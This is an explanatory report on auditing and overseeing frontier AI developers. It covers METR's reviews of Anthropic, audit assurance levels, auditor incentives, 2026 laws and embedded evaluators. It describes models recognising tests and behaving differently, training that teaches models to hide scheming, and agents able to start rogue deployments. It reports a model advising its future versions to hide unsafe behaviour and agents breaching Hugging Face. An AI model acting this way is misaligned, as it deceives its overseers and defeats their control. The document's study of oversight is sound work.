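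In a review of this kind, reviewers can find gaps in an argument, but they have to take the reported test results as given. It offers less assurance than the pilot review did, even though the models had become more capable.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more information. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. The review was part of a larger project in which METR measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

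### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

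METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic set the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it means the company should have its precautions ready.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differ on the size of the speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. By Brinsa's account,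 METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's published summary, which found that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, is consistent with this account.

The importance of the omission depends on how likely it was that the true speed-up exceeded 2. If, for illustration, the true speed-up follows a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that it is above 2 is about 46%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was too high, and the centre should be 1.77, the chance falls to about 22%. A reader would take "not yet" to mean that the speed-up was almost certainly not above 2, which neither figure supports.

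Anthropic's best guess in private was also below two, so the public sentence was not clearly false. It is one of the true but selective statements that laws against false claims handle badly. The usual reasons for redaction don't seem to explain the omission, though. Saying that the speed-up might exceed two would have given competitors almost nothing beyond what they could learn from "not yet by a factor of 2", but it would have let everyone else know that the company might already be obliged to take the precautions it had promised.

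Only someone with both versions of the report could have found this out, and the finding came 83 days after Anthropic published the public one. By then, the company had finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so METR's conclusion about the July models no longer covered the newest ones. Some at METR already went further. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had crossed the threshold.

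Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a company report that would include Anthropic's status under its Responsible Scaling Policy. He did not address the difference in wording in the post.

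McCandlish also defended the redactions in METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

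He has a point about the technical details. A document explaining what makes AI research faster would be useful to any developer, including careless ones. That is a reason to withhold the methods from the public, but a company could still show them to officials. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full text. For now, METR says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by The Indian Express.

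METR had more access in this study than in the pilot, but readers could see a smaller share of its evidence. This may be hard to avoid, because the best evidence about research speed is also the evidence competitors would most like to have.

### How far five reviews can be generalised

METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating every time, but this is limited evidence that Anthropic assessed the risk carefully. If 95% of current models pose a low risk of catastrophe, a company that wrote "low" on every report without running any tests would be right five times in a row about 77% of the time. The reviewers' comments on Anthropic's arguments are more informative, and they were less favourable, especially in May.

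All five reviews concern one company, which volunteered for them. A developer that invites outside criticism of its risk reports probably writes better ones than a developer that doesn't, so the results are likely better than they would be across the industry. METR's list of publications includes work on OpenAI's models and monitoring systems, but no comparable review of another developer's full risk report.

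Anthropic also influenced which parts of its work outsiders examined. METR lists no review of the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons. In that section, according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 it had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models helping to build biological weapons. The company deserves credit for disclosing something so embarrassing, but readers have only its own account of what happened. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, may ask for an outside review of the report, but had not done so when thezvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

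Relying on one main reviewer is a weakness even if the reviewer is good. METR's staff may share Anthropic's assumptions about which dangers matter and how to test for them, and a second team might have raised different objections. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next review. METR called the February argument inadequate, which suggests that this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic, but readers cannot know what a less dependent reviewer would have written.

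None of these reviews would reliably catch a company that fabricated its evidence. METR noticed the miscounted survey answer and the omitted doubt about the factor of two because Anthropic's own material revealed them. If Anthropic had altered the survey data or the private estimate before handing them over, METR would have had little to compare them with.

METR had some independent evidence about Opus 4.6, since it could test the model and watch what happened after its public release. It could do neither for Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so what it knew about them came from Anthropic's records and staff. A false story would be hard to keep consistent across about 15 interviews and several years of training data, and one employee could expose it. But to detect a competent fabrication,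 a reviewer would need to take the records directly from the company's systems or run the models without the company's help.

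## Third-party audits, the access they need and who pays for them

METR could review only the parts of Anthropic's work that the company opened to it, on terms the two had to agree each time. Aviation and company accounting have had outside checks for longer, and auditors' rights and the standards companies must meet are more settled there. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a similar system for developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It counts METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest audits of this kind, at the lowest of four levels. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so the paper partly describes work they hope to do themselves.

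### From scope to published opinion

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant hires an auditor to check its claims about cyberattacks. They first agree on the scope, meaning the dangers, systems and parts of the company the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues want audits, taken together, to cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. A single audit can cover less, but its report has to list what it left out and why. The auditor should also be free to widen the scope, for example to include another product that turns out to share the assistant's filters.

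The auditor also needs a standard for what is good enough, which it can draw from the law, industry practice and the company's own published policy. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced criteria for frontier AI that are both detailed and widely accepted. An auditor with only the company's safety policy to go by will have to pass a company that wrote a weak policy and followed it fully.

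Next the company gives the auditor access to its model, records and staff, under a contract that fixes how the auditor may use and store what it learns. If the company refuses access to something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could get a clean report by withholding damaging information.

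Before running any tests, the auditor writes down its questions, measures and failure threshold so that it can't pick a convenient measure afterwards. It keeps its test prompts from the company, which promises not to store or train on them. It may also plant marker text among the prompts, which would later show whether a model had learned from them. It repeats some of the company's own tests to check the published results.

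An auditor who repeats only a sample of a developer's tests may miss misreported results. Suppose the developer reported 40 internal tests and misreported two of them. An auditor who repeats eight, chosen at random, has about a 36% chance of picking at least one of the two. Repeating 20 raises the chance to about 76%. Neither sample would reveal a 41st test that the developer left off the list, which an auditor could find only through other evidence, such as computing logs.

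The company then sees a draft of the opinion and can correct errors of fact or supply missing evidence. It can also use this stage to put pressure on the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want a record of the company's objections and the auditor's answers. The final opinion states a conclusion, any reservations and the level of assurance. In one of their sample opinions, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing through the ordinary programming interface, that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which is a much weaker claim than that the system cannot do so.

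The full report goes to the company's directors and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also want each opinion to expire when the facts it relies on change. An opinion on the coding assistant might apply only to a named version with particular filter settings. They suggest checking things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, reviewing events such as a new release when they happen, and monitoring the product's behaviour automatically and continuously.

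### Checking a claim and judging a practice

An auditor can verify whether a claim is true or evaluate a practice against a standard. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, dated logs might confirm the coding assistant developer's claim that it finished all its cyberattack tests before release, even if those tests consisted of ten easy prompts. METR did both with Anthropic's February report. It verified a claim when it caught the miscounted survey answer, and it evaluated a practice when it objected to the focus on full automation.

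Most outside assessments so far have examined a single model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company's risks. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier one, such as an internal version of a coding assistant with no filters and much wider permissions. The audited product may also change afterwards, when an engineer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may help with the same task once another program has split it into innocent-looking steps. Finally, a company may protect its model weights poorly even if its public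 product is secure.

An audit would cover the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and the way it makes decisions. Computing records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews help an auditor judge how far to trust the documents, for example by showing who wrote them and under what pressure.

This is a convincing reason not to read a model audit as a verdict on the model's developer. But company-wide audits cost more, expose more secrets and require judgements about things like safety culture, on which competent auditors could easily disagree. An audit of a released model is still enough to check a narrow claim about what that model can do, provided the auditor states the audit's limits.

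### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. Each level gives auditors more access than the one before. The levels differ most in how much dishonesty there could be without making the audit unreliable.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Confidence | What it assumes about deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
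| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | Some confidence in narrow findings about that system | The company's statements are largely honest; the audit would miss deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view inside several systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Months at least | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence; can catch negligence and cherry-picked results | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the parts sampled are typical |
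| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; full records; authority to examine anything | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Conclusions are very likely to be true | Most concealment would come to light, if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Enough for a treaty between rival states | The company may cheat with great resources; only unknown methods of evasion or unknown flaws in cryptography would succeed |

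Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These could be, for example, companies that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

AAL-1 is a modest minimum standard, and some professions would not call it an audit. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors never claimed it does. An AI company that advertises a clean AAL-1 or AAL-2 result will probably benefit from the same misunderstanding, because neither level can reliably detect deliberate deception by the company.

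The scale also groups kinds of access that auditors don't always get together. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment section used the internal text but none of the underlying evidence, and would probably not qualify even for AAL-1. For its November work on automated research, METR had internal data and interviews of the kind that AAL-2 requires, but no access to the unreleased models. An auditor should therefore list what it saw as well as giving a level.

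Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in California's frontier AI law, so money is probably not the main obstacle for companies that large.

Much of the equipment for AAL-4 does not exist in a usable form. An auditor who assumes that the company may be cheating cannot trust its logs or the chips that produce them. The auditor would need logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, chips that can prove which code they are running, and a way to check the chips for tampering, which may mean taking some apart. The audit would also need several teams that share no tools or staff, so that compromising one would not compromise the rest. In January 2026, Brundage and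 colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic because auditors have yet to try these methods on a full-sized AI company.

### What each kind of access adds

When Casper and colleagues published their 2024 paper on black-box access, most outside evaluators could do little more than type questions into a finished product. Evaluators with only this access miss some failures. They also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, which matters for predicting what happens if the filter breaks.

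| Access | What the auditor can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Show that a failure exists and estimate how often it occurs on chosen requests | Whether a failure that did not appear is really absent |
| Grey-box, such as word probabilities | See near misses that ordinary answers conceal | Why the model came close to failing |
| A version without safeguards | Learn what the model could do for someone who removed or evaded the filters | Abilities that the model does not show when asked |
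| White-box | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities | How the company trained, tested and approved the model |
| Outside-the-box: code, data, test records, staff | Check what the company did and knew | How the model behaves in cases the company never recorded |

For example, two models might both refuse a dangerous request when an auditor tries it once, even though one has a 99.9% probability of refusing and the other 60%. An auditor with black-box access would have to repeat the request many times to tell them apart, whereas one with grey-box access, who can see the probabilities, may learn the difference from one attempt. Across thousands of requests, this saves a great deal of testing.

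Developers object that deeper access could leak their most valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues answered that an auditor can run experiments on a model without taking a copy. The developer can provide the necessary tools over a network or let the auditor work in a secure room on its premises, and contracts can set penalties for leaks. Companies planning a merger already do something like this when they let a small, separate team study each other's confidential figures.

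Progress since 2024 has been uneven. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had no more access than the public at the end of 2025. British and American government institutes had tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Some collaborations with government institutes had included access to a model's chain of thought or internal documents, but white-box access remained rare. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, had worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a protected zone inside Nvidia chips that hid the evaluator's tests from the developer and kept the evaluator from copying the model. They had tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

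METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that evaluators' access to records and staff has grown faster than their access to model weights. Records and staff are at least useful for checking claims about a company's conduct. An evaluator working inside the company with nearly an employee's access may also find things that no outsider would think to request.

### When the subject recognises the test

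More access would not have kept the laboratories that tested Volkswagen's diesel cars from being deceived. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds while nobody steers. When the readings matched that pattern, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

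Volkswagen knew what the test looked like, so its cars could pass it without obeying the limit, even if the laboratories were careful and honest. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that two of the three far exceeded the limit. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering regulators other explanations before it admitted what it had done.

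An AI developer could do the same by training its model on the auditor's known questions, or by sending requests from the auditor's account to a more cautious version. A model that recognizes it is being evaluated could also behave differently without any instruction from the developer. In each case, the auditor would measure behavior that customers don't encounter.

Suppose the coding assistant helps with one in 100 requests for an attack. An auditor who sends 3,000 such requests should see about 30 failures. If the company's software recognises 95% of the requests as tests and blocks them, only 150 are handled as an ordinary customer's would be. The auditor should then expect one or two failures, and has about a 22% chance of seeing none. Sending ten times as many requests would make it very unlikely that the auditor sees no failures, but the measured failure rate would still be about a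 twentieth of the true one.

Auditors can make their tests hard to recognise by buying access through an ordinary account, copying the pattern of real customers' requests and keeping their questions secret. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare the statistical patterns in the audited model's answers with those of the public product, to confirm that the two are the same. These steps work better against a dishonest company than against a model that recognises tests by itself, because the auditor may not know which features of a test the model recognises.

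### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

An auditor can have all the access it needs and still write a favourable report because it wants to be hired again. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard are the usual warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They would also keep auditors from depending on any one client. In other fields, the typical warning threshold is 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees coming from one client.

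That last rule is hard to apply to frontier AI. If all clients paid the same fee, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. There may not be that many developers near the frontier, let alone enough for several competing auditors. Auditors could take other work, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the threshold may have to be higher.

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, the researchers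 assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff remeasured a random sample of the emissions soon after the auditors did. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if they had invented numbers to let plants pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

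On these figures, a clean audit under the old system was almost worthless. Of every 100 plants, 59 broke the limit, and auditors reported at most seven of those. So at least 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports, or 56%, were over the limit. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit by at most about three percentage points.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. The scheme would also be harder to apply to AI. Technicians can measure smoke from the same chimney a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a developer's practices are. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who could all do the job. Parts of the scheme would still carry over, since a levy on developers could pay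 for audits and a second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests.

Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay auditors at AAL-3, and they wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. At the two levels below that, which they recommend now, the company could still pay. That is understandable while audits are voluntary, since no levy exists to fund them, but it means the auditors with the least access also depend most on the company.

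### Competing verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private auditors. A government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and license private bodies to achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies. They would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would monitor results and withdraw licences from those that fail.

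Licensing competing verifiers is appealing because officials don't have to write detailed technical rules that go out of date within months. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, praised a bill in Congress for licensing verifiers without fixing one testing method in law. The government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

Companies may shop for the most lenient verifier, and there is good evidence that this happens with car inspections. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

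Whether the threat of losing a licence outweighs the incentive to be lenient depends on how much future business the verifier would lose. If each client is worth $1 million in future profit, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, an honest unfavourable report costs the verifier $500,000 on average. A verifier with ten such clients would lose $10 million along with its licence, so a 5% chance that the government catches a false pass is enough to cancel the gain from leniency. For a verifier with only one client, the chance would have to be 50%. A market with few developers and many small verifiers is therefore the hardest to police.

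Bad verifiers may also be unlikely to be caught. Someone can measure a car's emissions after a bad inspection, but a verifier that ignores a small risk of catastrophe will probably look as good as a strict one for years, and outcomes would expose it only when the disaster happened. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent. Repeat checks on the verifiers' work would help. It would also help to have verifiers compete for licences and the government assign them to companies, although that would remove some of the pressure to keep prices down.

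### The rules in December 2026

Governments have begun to write audits into law, but they have mostly regulated auditors or relied on companies' promises. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September. Illinois's SB 315, a July law, goes further by requiring yearly audits. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks companies to use outside evaluators for models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

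| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who carries it out | From when | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors; state-designated verification organisations are an optional higher tier | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 under the statute | Unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The largest developers, every year | Independent auditors | 2028 | Binding state law |
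| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk; outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Signing is voluntary; the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | An external auditor | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary, with no legal penalty |

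California's laws define who may call themselves an AI auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, have interests that would impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. These rules are sensible, but they let the company choose and pay its auditor.

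Companies will have some reason to volunteer, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. This makes the independence rules more important, since a lenient audit could be worth a good deal of money to the company that bought it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

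Nine days after signing them, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also convened an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, and raised the possibility of placing the designated verification organisations inside frontier companies, Mondaq reported.

The EU Code is narrower than an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the term, because it concerns tests of a model rather than a check on the whole company. A signatory can also do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow.

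Congress has not yet passed anything comparable. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. An independent organisation would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This would require evaluation as well as verification, and a definition of "acceptable" that two verifiers would apply in the same way. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

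In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a full House vote was possible in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 2 December, Keith (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats take control of the House in January. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes first, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

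Its effect on state audits is also unsettled. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers on outside audits, among other things, which could have displaced the Illinois requirement. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective, and it would be hard to rank a yearly audit by a firm the company chose against a less frequent one by a federally licensed verifier.

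## Evaluators working inside the companies

A yearly audit or a test before release shows outsiders an AI company at one moment. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies called for more continuous scrutiny by evaluators who would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this on 12 September in an essay that also urged the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would do the same.

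Evaluators had already wanted something like this. In January 2025, METR argued in a post that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI's risks, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it.

### What a test of the finished model misses

AI companies use their own models before releasing them, and they never release some models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, according to The Indian Express. A rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to any of them, although the company's researchers were already working with them.

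A model may also be able to do more damage inside its developer than in a customer's hands. Developers increasingly run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. An agent that helps build the next model may need to read the company's source code, start jobs on its computers and change training data, and no customer could give it those permissions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents breached the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

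Training can also leave problems that a later test will not reveal. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts it scores as good. If the scoring is flawed, the model can earn rewards by cheating, and may learn to hide it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that evaluating the final version will not be enough to catch scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments" that cover copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), records of the model's attempts at tasks, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

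A developer's response to warning signs can change how reassuring a passed test is. Suppose one in ten models would scheme, and a test catches 80% of the schemers and never flags a model that wouldn't scheme. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being a schemer. Now suppose an early version failed the test, and the developer kept training it until it passed. If such training removes the tendency half the time and only teaches the model to hide it the other half, the model that passes has a 50% chance of being a schemer. Both models have the same test result, so only someone who has seen the training history can tell them apart.

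The public knows of one example of what training records can contain because OpenAI chose to publish it. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Employee-like access helps mainly because an evaluator can follow up on something unexpected. An outside auditor of the coding assistant from the earlier sections would ask for the logs of its cyberattack tests. An evaluator inside the company might read an engineer's passing remark about a training run that a colleague stopped early, and then ask to see that run. The outside auditor could not request the run without knowing it existed.

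Working on the premises can also protect secrets better than sending documents out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists this among the advantages of embedding. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI in the summer. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

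Companies still worry that evaluators could carry what they learn to rivals, which is reasonable because a few evaluators work for several competitors at once. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator with secrets from every leading company would be an attractive target, and it needs better security as companies give it more access.

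### METR's pilot with four companies

The broadest attempt so far predates the September pledges. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

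METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It asked what harmful actions the agents were able to take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards (opportunity).

METR ran its own tests of the internal models and of public ones, and combined the results with what the companies told it, their system cards and other published research. It also drew on a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read Anthropic's description of its monitoring would probably have missed the vulnerabilities.

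METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They did not have the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months as the models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The assessment covered each company's use of AI as a whole, whatever models it was running, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals regardless of releases. This answers the objection that audits of one product can mislead people about the company behind it. It also makes the result somewhat less precise, because "plausibly" is METR's judgement after weighing very different kinds of evidence, and another team could weigh them differently.

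METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small corrections and additions in response. METR considered this an improvement on some earlier arrangements that required it to submit reports for approval.

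Even so, any company in the pilot could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth joined and withdrew after seeing an unfavourable draft. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It said that no undisclosed redaction was that relevant, though some removed interesting supporting details.

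METR openly acknowledged that needing the companies' goodwill affected what it published. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, which is close to ordinary editing. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which seems a greater loss because a regulator or large customer would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards. But the four rivals might not have agreed to take part if METR had planned to rank them, and a first attempt without rankings was probably better than none.

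### What outsiders asked for in September

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which do this kind of work. The evaluators among them stand to benefit if the idea is adopted on good terms, but most of the letter's demands would make their findings easier to trust as well as their jobs easier.

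The letter's most demanding condition is on access. The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees have when they assess comparable risks, including access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces, and to be able to talk candidly with relevant staff one to one. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

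The remaining conditions concern the evaluators' freedom to reach and publish conclusions. No AI company should own or govern them, they should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, and their payment should not depend on their findings. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, and should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions are unwelcome.

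The signatories accept that a company may use a "time-limited redaction process" to protect its critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. This wording limits how long the company can take to redact a report, but does not obviously limit how long the redacted passages stay hidden. A company could remove most of the evidence from a report within two weeks, citing intellectual property and public safety, and claim to have complied.

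GovAI's paper came out on 21 September, and at least two of its eight authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, had also signed the letter. It lists seven questions to settle when designing an embedded assessment: its scope, how evaluators gather information, its duration, its timing, the terms of engagement, what evaluators may disclose, and whom they alert if they find something dangerous. The letter has a good deal on information and disclosure but nothing specific on duration or timing.

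GovAI recommends that companies start assessments now and cover at least three areas: how they monitor their internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. Assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic finished three models in about four months, so even a quarterly report could be a model behind when it comes out.

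Apollo's design, which it later agreed on with OpenAI, starts from specific claims. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training avoided rewarding models for subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions), whether strong tests fail to elicit it, whether models have not attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

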